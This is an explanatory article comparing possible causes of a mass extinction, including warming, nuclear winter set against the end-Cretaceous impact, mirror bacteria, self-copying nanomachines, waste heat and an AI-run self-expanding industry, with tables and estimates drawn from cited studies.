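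The table shows roughly how long each cause would have to continue. The time for warming is based on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with emissions staying at the 2026 level.

| Cause | What it would take | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | Loss of about 99.6% of wild habitat | About 200 years at the average pace of 1850–2000, then decades to centuries for the last species to die |
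| Hunting and introduced species | No realistic route to 75% by themselves | – |
| Warming, at the disputed 5.2°C threshold | 8,400 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide | About 200 years |
| Warming of 10°C | 19,000 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide | About 440 years |
| Unstable carbon cycle, if Rothman is right | Ocean uptake of 155–465 billion tonnes of carbon | Decades to cross the threshold, about 10,000 years for the full effect |

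Warming of 10°C would require burning fossil fuels containing about 5,200 billion tonnes of carbon, roughly all that people are ever likely to extract. Warming could reach that level sooner if emissions rose steeply, as they do in Penn and Deutsch's high-emission scenario. Warming largely stops within decades once carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, but the deep ocean keeps losing oxygen for centuries, and forest fragments keep losing species.

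## Could nuclear war or another loss of sunlight cause a mass extinction?

A long loss of sunlight can cause a mass extinction, as it did after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. A nuclear war could wipe out many species but probably not three quarters of them, because enough light would remain for some plants to grow. This is uncertain because researchers have mostly modelled how such a war would affect crops and people, and hardly any have modelled its effects on wild species.

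### The first hours after the asteroid

The asteroid was about 10 km wide and hit Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula at roughly 20 km a second. *Dinosaurs died out within hours, new study suggests* (Paul, 2026) puts the energy of the impact at 100 trillion tonnes of TNT. The world's nuclear weapons have more than 100,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, or at least 1.5 billion tonnes of TNT, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The impact therefore released tens of thousands of times as much energy as exploding all of these weapons would.

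The blast and tsunamis killed life across a wide region. Elsewhere, the damage came from material the impact threw into the air. Vaporised rock rose high above the ground, condensed into droplets and fell back around the world, producing heat through friction with the air. Earlier calculations suggested that this heat could kill unsheltered animals but not ignite living plants.

In July 2026, Brandon Johnson of Purdue University and colleagues added very fine dust to the calculation. Geologists had found a layer of it above the droplets at a site in North Dakota. According to AGU's *Chicxulub impact dust set the dinosaurs’ world on fire* (2026), the dust would have kept heat from escaping into space and made the heat at the ground 3.5 times as intense, enough to start wildfires. *Dinosaur-killing asteroid may have caused firestorms* puts the heat at about 17 times the lethal limit for humans.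 Johnson thinks the heat could have killed nearly everything without shelter within an hour or two.

The best evidence for these fires comes from North America, fairly close to the impact, so the fires may have been weaker elsewhere. Heat can't explain the extinctions at sea, because even shallow water protects animals from it. Johnson could be right about the dinosaurs, but something else must have killed most marine species.

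### Darkness and cold

A collapse of photosynthesis most likely caused the extinctions at sea, as it would have starved the animals that depended on plankton. Photosynthesis largely stops when sunlight falls below 1% of normal, according to UCAR's *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary*. Researchers agree that the impact blocked a lot of sunlight but disagree about whether soot, sulphur or dust blocked the most.

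Sediments from the time contain soot all over the world. In simulations with 15 billion tonnes of soot in the air, photosynthesis is impossible for more than a year, and the land cools by as much as 28°C and the oceans by as much as 11°C. Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016) argue in *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary* that conditions were much milder. They think the soot came from oil-rich rock at the impact site and never made the world completely dark. In their simulations, it causes severe cold at middle and high latitudes and drought nearer the equator.

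The rock at the site was also rich in sulphur, which forms a haze that reflects sunlight. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* simulated the effect of 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide on several climates. The whole planet froze over when the simulation started from the climate of the last ice age, but not when it started from the preindustrial climate.

Dust may have mattered most. *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* (Senel, Kaskes and colleagues, 2023) used the size of dust grains from the North Dakota site in a climate model. In the model, the dust stayed in the air for up to 15 years and cooled the surface by up to 15°C. It stopped photosynthesis worldwide for almost 620 days, while soot and sulphur had weaker effects that lasted less than six months, according to Discover's *Did a dust plume kill the dinosaurs*. Clay Tabor of the University of Connecticut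 points out in Lopatka's *The dust that may have killed the dinosaurs* that some earlier studies found soot to be the main cause of darkness.

This disagreement matters for nuclear war because burning cities would produce a lot of soot but very little rock dust. If dust caused most of the extinctions, the impact is a poor guide to what a nuclear war would do.

The pattern of survival fits a collapse of plant growth. All the dinosaurs except birds died out, as did the ammonites, shelled relatives of squid. Peter Sheehan and David Fastovsky found in 1992 that about 90% of land vertebrate species in eastern Montana disappeared, but only about 10% of freshwater ones. Many river animals live on dead leaves and other debris, which would have lasted a while after plants stopped growing. But water would also have sheltered them from the heat, so their survival isn't enough to tell whether the heat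 or the collapse of plant growth killed the land animals.

### How a nuclear war could block sunlight

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. It would happen in four steps:

1. Nuclear explosions start many fires at once. If there is enough fuel and little wind, these can merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air draws in wind from all sides.
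2. The column carries soot to the top of the weather layer. Sunlight then heats the soot, which warms the air around it and lifts it higher.
3. In the stratosphere, no rain washes the soot out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years.
4. The soot absorbs sunlight that would have reached the ground. Land cools within weeks and the sea more slowly, and rainfall declines.

In 2007, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues simulated a small and a large nuclear war, and in 2019 Owen Toon and colleagues simulated wars of intermediate size. The first row of the table is for a simulated war fought with bombs the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima.

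| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Greatest global cooling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small bombs | 5 | about 1.25°C | still 0.5°C colder after ten years |
| India and Pakistan, 250 bombs of 15–100 kilotons | 16–36 | 2–5°C | more than ten years |
| United States and Russia, thousands of warheads | 150 | 7–8°C | still about 4°C colder after ten years |

In the largest simulated war, much of North America cools by more than 20°C and much of Eurasia by more than 30°C. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated this case in 2019 with a more detailed model. Temperatures fell further in the first few years, but the soot cleared sooner, so the 2007 figure for cooling after ten years is probably too high. Robock worked on both studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

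In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used such simulations to estimate crop losses. World calorie production in the simulations fell by about 7% with 5 million tonnes of soot and by about 90% with 150 million tonnes. They estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine.

Wild plants would suffer too. In Toon and colleagues' simulations, net primary production (NPP) falls by 15–30% on land and 5–15% at sea. *Climatic and ecological responses to Bennu-type asteroid collisions* gives larger losses, 36% on land and 25% at sea, for an impact that puts up to 400 million tonnes of dust into the air and cools the world by up to 4°C. Soot blocks much more light than the same weight of dust, so 150 million tonnes of soot would probably do more harm than this impact.

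As the sky cleared, ultraviolet light would endanger plants and plankton. Hot soot in the stratosphere damages the ozone layer, and Charles Bardeen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that 150 million tonnes of soot would destroy up to 75% of the world's ozone. The soot would block ultraviolet light at first, but it would thin out before the ozone recovered.

### Would the soot rise high enough?

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, think the smaller war would not cause a nuclear winter. In 2018 they simulated the fires to estimate how much soot would reach the upper air, whereas Robock's group had assumed 5 million tonnes. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below 12 km, where rain would soon remove it.

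Reisner's group also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, and got much the same cooling as Robock had. The two groups therefore agree fairly well on the effects of soot at that height, but disagree about how much would reach it.

Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that Reisner's group had modelled a part of Atlanta with much less to burn than the crowded centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, so no firestorm formed. They also complained that other researchers could not easily get the data and code needed to check the result. Reisner's group answered that Robock's assumptions were too pessimistic.

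Evidence from real fires supports parts of both arguments. In 2017, sunlight heated smoke from Canadian forest fires, and the smoke rose from 12 km to 23 km within two months, so soot can keep rising once it is high enough. But the Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm and the more powerful Nagasaki bomb did not, so a burning city doesn't always send up a tall column of smoke.

Whether a nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter may depend on how much fuel there is to burn. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found in 2020 that fires could send soot high enough to cool the world for years only if the fuel was dense. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, notes that estimates of how well modern cities burn vary so widely that nuclear winter would be impossible at one extreme and guaranteed at the other.

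### Official reviews

The US Congress requested an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It concluded that researchers understand the climate's response fairly well, but know much less about fires and ecosystems.

The committee proposed that future studies model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. These are much smaller than the wars researchers imagined in the 1980s, partly because arsenals have shrunk and the committee expects countries to use only about half of their weapons. If soot rose in proportion to warheads from Xia's largest case, which has 4,400, a war with 2,000 would produce about 70 million tonnes. The amount could be higher if the first warheads hit the densest cities, or much lower if most warheads hit missile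 silos.

The National Academies committee expects plant growth to fall in cold northern forests, but can't say what would happen in dry regions, where both rain and evaporation would decrease. At sea, the light available for photosynthesis could fall by up to 50%. Stronger mixing would increase the supply of nutrients to the surface by about 30%, which would offset a little of the loss. Hungry people might also clear tropical forest for farmland. The committee mentions local extinctions but gives no worldwide figure.

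The UN General Assembly set up its own panel of 21 scientists in December 2024. The panel's report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Jehn's review, a submission to that panel, describes ecosystems as one of the main gaps in the research. Pugwash reports that researchers at the Stockholm workshop presented models in which staple crops in the far north fail almost completely for up to five years and fisheries decline sharply.

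### Nuclear war and the asteroid compared

The table compares the largest simulated war with the asteroid impact. The lower soot figure for the asteroid is the largest amount simulated in *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, by Kaiho and Oshima.

| | Large nuclear war | End-Cretaceous impact |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | up to 150 million tonnes | 2,600 to 15,000 million tonnes |
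| Rock dust | very little | about 2 trillion tonnes of pulverised rock, only part of it fine enough to stay up |
| Sunlight at the darkest time | about 17–50% of normal | under 1%, though Kaiho and colleagues dispute this |
| Time without photosynthesis | none worldwide | up to about 20 months |
| Global cooling | 7–8°C | up to 15°C in the dust simulations |
| Length of the cold | about ten years or more | about 20–30 years |
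| Intense heat | in and around burning cities | possibly worldwide |

The sunlight figures for a war are rough calculations. In Toon and colleagues' simulations, 36 million tonnes of soot cuts sunlight by 35%, leaving 65%. If each extra tonne blocks the same share of the remaining light, 150 million tonnes would leave 0.65^(150/36), or about 17%. The upper figure assumes that the National Academies' worst case, a 50% loss of sunlight, applies to a war of this size.

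The same rule gives the amount of soot needed to reduce sunlight to 1%:

soot needed = known soot × ln(0.01) ÷ ln(share of light left by the known soot)

Stopping photosynthesis worldwide would take about 390 million tonnes of soot based on Toon's figures, or 1,000 million based on the National Academies' worst case. That is roughly three to seven times as much as the largest simulated war produces. The real amount could be higher, because soot particles clump when crowded, and clumps block less light for their weight. Extra warheads would also add less and less soot once the densest cities had burned.

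### Could a nuclear war kill 75% of species?

The only worldwide estimates for wild species come from Kunio Kaiho of Tohoku University, who also worked on the soot theory of the asteroid impact. Kaiho (2022), in *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future*, related the amount of soot and cooling to the share of animal species lost. By this method, a war between India and Pakistan would eliminate 10–20% of animal species and a war between the United States and Russia 40–50%, compared with 70% for the asteroid impact.

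Kaiho then combined war with warming, pollution and deforestation. Without a war, the most likely loss is 12–14% of species. A major war raises it to 28–31%, or to 43–51% if the other pressures also follow their worst-case paths. A revised estimate in 2023 gives losses of about 40–70% for land vertebrates and 25–50% for marine animals, including margins of error. All of these estimates are below the 75% loss usually used to define a mass extinction.

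These percentages are much less certain than they look. The asteroid impact is the only past extinction event in the soot comparison, so the figures for nuclear war depend on how Kaiho estimates extinctions for amounts of soot between zero and the asteroid's. They also depend on how much soot the asteroid produced. If it was 15 billion tonnes, the largest war would produce only 1% as much.

Conditions that destroy crops don't necessarily cause extinctions. A single frost in the growing season can ruin a wheat harvest, but many wild plants can survive several bad years as seeds or roots. A species goes extinct only if all its populations die out, including those in the mildest places. However, the tropics have most of the world's species, and many tropical plants and animals can't survive even a light frost. The number of extinctions would therefore depend heavily on how far temperatures fell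 in the tropics, and for how long.

The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago offers a partial test. It was the largest eruption of the past two million years, and some simulations show it cooling the world by several degrees for several years, yet palaeontologists have found no wave of extinctions at that time. This suggests that many species can survive a short, severe cold spell. But Toba's effect on the climate is disputed, and wild animals then had far more habitat to recover in.

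Fallout would probably add few extinctions to the worldwide total. It would kill many animals near the targets, but elk, deer and wild boar are about as common around Chernobyl as in uncontaminated reserves nearby. Starving survivors could do more damage over a wider area by hunting and clearing forests.

Nuclear war alone is therefore unlikely to cause the loss of 75% of species. That would probably require far more soot than researchers expect, or a long series of other pressures on the surviving species. A loss of 10% or more is plausible if as much soot reaches the stratosphere as Robock's group assumes. If Reisner is right about how high the soot rises, cold and darkness could cause few extinctions worldwide.

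### Solar geoengineering and asteroid deflection

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a small share of sunlight, for example with sulphur sprayed into the stratosphere. The main danger to wildlife is a sudden stop, because the particles would fall out within a year or two and the warming they had offset would return quickly. Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 years of spraying that ended abruptly. Many species could not keep up with the warming that followed, because they would have to move more than 10 km a year to stay in the same temperatures, compared with about 3 km a year at the present pace of warming. A sudden stop could therefore make warming deadlier by speeding it up, although the final temperature would be about the same as if nobody had sprayed. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in the same year that countries would have months to restart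 the spraying before most of the warming returned, so a lasting stop would probably require a disaster that disabled every country able to spray.

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that any technology able to steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Impacts like the end-Cretaceous one happen only about once in 100 million years, so even a small yearly chance of misuse could exceed the natural risk. But moving an asteroid that large is far beyond present technology. In 2022, NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. An asteroid 10 km wide has roughly 300,000 times the mass, so shifting its path by the radius of the Earth over ten years would take about two million such hits. Kaiho and Oshima estimate that such an impact would cause a mass extinction only if it hit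 the roughly 13% of the Earth's surface where the rock contains enough oil and other organic matter. A smaller asteroid would be easier to steer and could still kill a great many people, but nuclear missiles would be faster and easier to aim.

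## Could self-copying organisms, self-copying machines or waste heat destroy the biosphere?

Nothing that exists today could destroy the biosphere in any of these ways. The most pressing danger is mirror bacteria, artificial microbes that might become possible in 10 to 30 years. If the published warnings are right, mirror bacteria could kill a large share of animal and plant species. Waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable if energy use on its surface kept growing by 2% a year for about 350 years. Machines that copy themselves by consuming living matter are far more speculative.

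Clearing most wild land or burning most fossil fuel takes billions of people many decades. A self-copying organism or machine could spread from a single laboratory escape, because every copy makes more copies. Waste heat also grows exponentially if energy use rises by a fixed percentage each year.

### Doubling from one gram

All life on Earth weighs about 2,200 billion tonnes in live weight, or 2.2 × 10¹⁸ grams. Something that weighs one gram would have to double about 61 times to match it. Starting with a tonne, a million times as much, would save only 20 of those doublings, so the starting weight matters far less than the time each doubling takes.

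| Doubling time | Example | Time to grow from one gram to the weight of all life |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | An imagined molecular machine | 17 hours |
| 20 minutes | Gut bacteria in ideal laboratory conditions | 20 hours |
| 1 day | A slower microbe | 2 months |
| 1 year | Factories that build their own equal every year | 61 years |
| 35 years | An economy that grows by 2% a year | 2,100 years |

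Exponential growth adds most of the mass in the last few doublings. Something that doubled in mass every year would still weigh less than 1% of all life after 54 years, but would match it seven years later.

In practice, nothing grows like this for long. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes in a laboratory, yet it has never outgrown the rest of life. Its food runs out, viruses and predators kill it, and cells in the middle of a dense colony starve. The arithmetic shows only that a small starting population does not guarantee safety. Whether a new organism or machine could take over depends on which of the usual limits it would escape.

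### Why mirror bacteria might escape the usual limits

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life builds DNA and RNA almost entirely from right-handed units, and proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. It could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and all these molecules would have to be reversed at once.

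In the best-known warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues (2024) argue that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe.

Their argument is that living things recognise each other through molecules that fit together by shape, much as a left-handed glove fits only a left hand. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the single-celled predators that eat bacteria might fail to recognise or digest them. Most antibiotics, whether made by competing microbes or used as medicines, would not fit their targets either.

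Immune systems could fail to stop mirror bacteria at several stages. In people and other vertebrates, some cells detect bacteria with receptors that match common bacterial molecules. Immune cells then cut the bacteria's proteins into pieces and display them, which helps other cells make antibodies. According to Adamala and colleagues, experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and don't reliably trigger antibodies. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though researchers know less about their defences.

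Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried about synthetic mirror life at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that Hand changed his mind after looking at the earlier stages of the immune response. An animal that can't detect an infection may never start making the antibodies that could stop it.

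Ordinary bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria would leak in too. If nothing cleared them, they could multiply without being adapted to their host, so one strain might infect very different species.

Mirror bacteria could drive species extinct because they could infect many kinds of host and also live without one. A disease that depends on a single host species usually fades when that species becomes rare, but mirror bacteria living in soil and water would go on infecting the last survivors. The amphibian fungus also has many hosts, but it has probably wiped out fewer than a fifth of the species it is known to have harmed. To cause a mass extinction, mirror bacteria would have to be much deadlier than the fungus, and to many more kinds of animals and plants.

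Nobody has estimated what share of species mirror bacteria would wipe out. Adamala and colleagues say they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, quotes the longer technical report behind that article as warning that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable species to extinction. Both statements are consistent with losses well below 75% of species.

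Mirror bacteria would be unlikely to end all life, although the headline of The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* makes that much stronger claim. Natural bacteria have no immune system like an animal's for mirror bacteria to evade. Mirror bacteria could take food and space from them but probably would not eliminate them everywhere, least of all deep underground, and even if they did, the mirror bacteria themselves would be alive.

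### Would mirror bacteria thrive?

The biggest doubt is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food. It could not easily digest natural proteins or most natural sugars, for the same reason that natural predators could not easily digest it. Adamala and colleagues reply that many places, including the insides of animals, contain enough nutrients to feed common bacteria even if only nutrients without handedness are counted. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, gives fatty acids and some fermentation products as examples, but notes that such food is relatively scarce.

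Mirror bacteria could make up for having less food by losing fewer of their number to viruses and predators. If a natural bacterium divides once a day and viruses and predators kill half its population daily, its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium that divides only every two days but loses 10% of its population a day would grow by 27% a day (√2 × 0.9 = 1.27). If food were so scarce that it divided only every two weeks, its numbers would shrink by 5% a day. Nobody knows which example is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs from place to place.

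Mirror microbes that live on light and carbon dioxide would avoid much of the food problem, since neither has a handedness that matters to them. Ornes notes that *Wired* warned about such microbes in 2010. They would still have to compete with natural algae and bacteria for light, phosphorus and iron.

The evidence about immune systems is also incomplete. Glycans, the sugar chains on the surfaces of cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems recognise both. Some defences, such as stomach acid, don't depend on handedness. But experiments with single mirror proteins can't show how a body would respond to a whole living cell with thousands of them.

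Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas told Ornes that mirror life would be about "position 382" on a list of dangers to humanity. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, which is a view about when the danger could arrive rather than how bad it would be.

The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop where other specialists also disagreed about whether self-copying mirror cells would be a threat in nature. Their open questions included whether such cells could survive outdoors, whether predators would eat them, and how quickly an immune system would respond. These questions concern the warning's central claims, which are therefore not settled.

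The 38 signatures are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone still unconvinced would not have signed. But several signatories had hoped to build mirror cells themselves, and people who give up their own projects deserve more attention than outsiders with nothing to lose. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared a US National Science Foundation grant to explore the technology, and says she was embarrassed not to have seen the danger first. Most of the group say they began as sceptics.

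Some people have also questioned the warning's funding. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, notes that public agencies paid for much of the early research on mirror biology, while philanthropies linked to concern about existential risk have supported much of the work on its dangers. This is a good reason for other groups to test the claims. Researchers could do much of this testing by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, without making anything that can reproduce.

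### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

Most of the dispute is about how much to restrict, since few scientists defend creating a mirror organism. The main decisions so far are recommendations and funding policies, not laws:

- In February 2025, participants at a conference on the future of biotechnology at Asilomar, California, signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks.
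- In June 2025, the Institut Pasteur in Paris brought together scientists, ethicists and officials to discuss possible international rules.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium in 2025.
- In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, urged public and private funders to refuse research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have since ruled out such grants. Britain's main public research funder took a milder step and added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.
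- In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for clear red lines and suggested a global forum to set them.

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains why treatment would not be an adequate defence. A few existing antibiotics might work in people, and laboratories could probably develop new drugs and vaccines. But making enough of them would be very hard, and protecting every affected species would probably be impossible. Containment could also fail, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories.

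*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists. It recommends that the United States promise never to make one, even if it suspects another country of trying, and work with China on shared restraint. Such restraint would be sensible even if the danger turned out to be small, because mirror bacteria have few benefits that can't be had in other ways. Their main proposed use is manufacturing mirror molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make without living cells.

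Restricting mirror-image molecules would hinder the development of useful drugs, because these molecules last longer in the body than ordinary drugs and are less likely to provoke an unwanted immune response. Adamala and others would stop research short of making a mirror ribosome, the mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in a cell. Zhu wants that research to remain allowed because it could make medicines cheaper, and thinks a mirror ribosome is still far from a living organism.

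Accounts differ on whether anyone is trying to make a mirror organism. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying, while Kalra and colleagues say some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Both could be right, because a laboratory can state a goal without actively working on it.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still gives 10 to 30 years as the time scientists might need to create mirror life. The Scientist reports an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars, which few besides governments and large companies could afford. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, which would be useful but would not remove mirror bacteria from the wild.

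### Machines that eat living matter

The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a mechanical version of the same danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined bacteria-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing individual atoms. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Tough machines of this kind might consume more kinds of food than real bacteria do and turn the biosphere to dust within days. The idea became known as "grey goo".

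In the 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*, Robert Freitas, a researcher on molecular machines, found that self-copying machines would be slowed by limits on their energy, their speed of travel and the heat they would produce. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment.

Freitas assumed that taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as machinery would use about 100 million joules per kilogram. Burning a kilogram of dry plant matter releases only about 18 million joules, so machines without another source of power would have to burn more than five kilograms for every kilogram they rebuilt. The burnt matter would be lost too, so the need for fuel wouldn't reduce the damage to the biosphere.

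Self-copying machines soon run out of food in one place, however fast they can double, so their spread depends on how fast they travel. A steady wind of 10 metres a second would take about 23 days to carry them halfway around the Earth. Machines released in one place therefore could not spread worldwide in 17 hours unless they travelled much faster than wind. People could shorten the time by releasing them in many places at once.

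Self-copying machines that converted all of life's dry matter, about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, would release about 1.1 × 10²³ joules of heat if, as Freitas assumed, each kilogram released 10⁸ joules. Freitas calculated that machines slow enough to add only 4°C to global temperatures would need about 20 months. Their heat would average 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, about as much as doubling carbon dioxide adds. Faster machines would give off heat at a higher rate and be easier for satellites to find.

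Freitas's 4°C is probably too high for such a short period, because the same heat would warm the top 75 metres of the sea by only about 1°C. The machines could finish sooner if they got all their energy from their food, because that would release less than a fifth as much heat in total. Heat would still limit their speed, but they could consume everything in about four months instead of 20 without heating the Earth any faster than Freitas's machines would.

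Slow self-copying machines would be harder to detect by their heat. Spread over 20 years, the total heat Freitas calculated would add only about a third of a watt per square metre, although people would see forests disappearing. Freitas proposed monitoring the Earth's surface with infrared satellites, researching defences and banning experiments with machines that find their own food and reproduce.

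All of this assumes that somebody can build such machines. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already build precise structures from molecules. Cells show that self-copying molecular machinery is possible, but they are soft, work in water and have had billions of years to evolve. They don't show that hard machines could do the same work faster or survive outdoors.

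Drexler also came to think that useful manufacturing would not need free-living machines. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler proposed fixed factories that build with very small tools. These would run on prepared chemicals and supplied power, so they could not move around, consume plants or evolve. A factory could make the parts for another factory even though no single machine could copy itself. A free-living machine that could copy itself would be harder to build and no better at making things.

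This addresses fears of an accident better than fears of an attack. Phoenix and Drexler accept that someone could build a destructive replicator on purpose, though it would be very difficult and there would be little reason to do it. They think ordinary weapons made by advanced factories are a more serious worry, because such weapons would be easier to build and governments would want them.

### Waste heat from ordinary growth

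An industry could destroy life with its waste heat, even if it consumed no living matter. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it powers a car, a computer or a lamp. The world uses about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), which is only 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface of 510 trillion square metres.

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre, nearly 100 times as much. The time until waste heat reaches a given level depends on the growth rate:

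years = ln(level ÷ 0.04) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 2% growth a year, waste heat would be about as large as the heating from doubled carbon dioxide in about 230 years (4.58 ÷ 0.0198). The table also includes two higher levels, the extra heat that could start a runaway greenhouse and the sunlight the Earth now absorbs.

| Growth in energy use | Doubled carbon dioxide (3.9 watts per m²) | Possible runaway greenhouse (40 watts per m²) | Absorbed sunlight (240 watts per m²) |
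|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 920 years | 1,390 years | 1,740 years |
| 1% a year | 460 years | 690 years | 870 years |
| 2% a year | 230 years | 350 years | 440 years |
| 3% a year | 155 years | 230 years | 290 years |
| Doubling every year | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |

The extra heat needed to trigger a runaway greenhouse effect is the difference between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the most heat that can escape through a steamy atmosphere, about 280 watts per square metre. Unlike carbon dioxide, nuclear power would add new heat, so enough of it certainly could push the planet over that limit.

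If waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight, the planet would have to shed twice as much heat as it does now. Even if the air trapped the same share of heat as it does today, the planet's temperature in kelvin would rise by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19, taking the average surface temperature from 15°C to about 70°C. Extra water vapour would raise it much further.

In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam used simple climate models to study this problem for Earth-like planets in general. In their models, if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1% a year, its planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. The table gives a similar result for the Earth, but this is hardly independent support, because both calculations compound a growth rate until energy use reaches a physical limit.

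**Slower growth** would postpone the problem by centuries or remove it. If energy use rose by a constant 0.4 terawatts each year, waste heat would take about 4,800 years to rival the heating from doubled carbon dioxide. Growth in energy use has already slowed, and energy use per person has fallen in several rich countries. Nothing in the past suggests that steady percentage growth can last for 350 years.

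**Solar power collected on Earth** adds much less heat if the ground beneath was already dark, because the sunlight would have warmed it anyway. A panel that absorbs 90% of sunlight adds almost no heat on a roof that also absorbs 90%. Bright desert sand may absorb only 65%, so the same panel there adds heat equal to 25% of the sunlight. If it turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity, it adds more heat than it supplies in power.

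Solar power has its own upper limit. An average of about 185 watts of sunlight per square metre reaches the Earth's surface. Panels with 20% efficiency covering all land and ocean would supply about 950 times as much energy as people use today, but would leave plants without light. If demand grew by 2% a year, it would exceed this supply in about 350 years. The surface reflects roughly 24 watts per square metre, so making it completely black would add at most that much heat. This is less than the margin before a runaway greenhouse, but several times the effect of doubled carbon dioxide.

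**Industry in space** could radiate its heat away without warming the Earth, but any power it beamed to Earth would all become extra heat here. People might also offset waste heat by reflecting more sunlight. Offsetting 40 watts per square metre would mean reflecting about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, which would leave less light for plants.

The source of the energy is also unclear. Reaching 40 watts per square metre takes about 20,000 terawatts. Burning all the fossil fuel people are ever likely to extract, about 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, could supply that for roughly four months. Only working fusion plants, power beamed from space or a vast expansion of nuclear fission could sustain that output for long.

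At ordinary growth rates, more than a century would also pass between serious warming from waste heat and a possible runaway greenhouse, which is ample time to stop building power stations. Waste heat therefore firmly limits growth but is unlikely to cause extinction unless growth becomes much faster.

### AI-run industry

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argues in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI and robots could eventually run an industry that expands itself. AI would first direct human workers. Robots would then replace those workers in factories that build more robots and factories. Forethought estimates that such an industry could double about once a year using roughly today's physical technology, and that very small machines might later make it grow faster.

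At that speed, the last row of the table applies. If an industry started out using as much energy as the whole world does now, its waste heat would rival the heating from doubled carbon dioxide within seven years and could start a runaway greenhouse within ten.

A growing industry that ran on solar power would probably run out of land before its waste heat became the main problem. Solar farms in sunny places average about 10 watts per square metre of ground, day and night. Supplying 20 terawatts would take 2 million square kilometres, less than 2% of ice-free land. Six more doublings would cover all of it. By then, the industry could have caused a mass extinction on land by clearing nearly all wild habitat.

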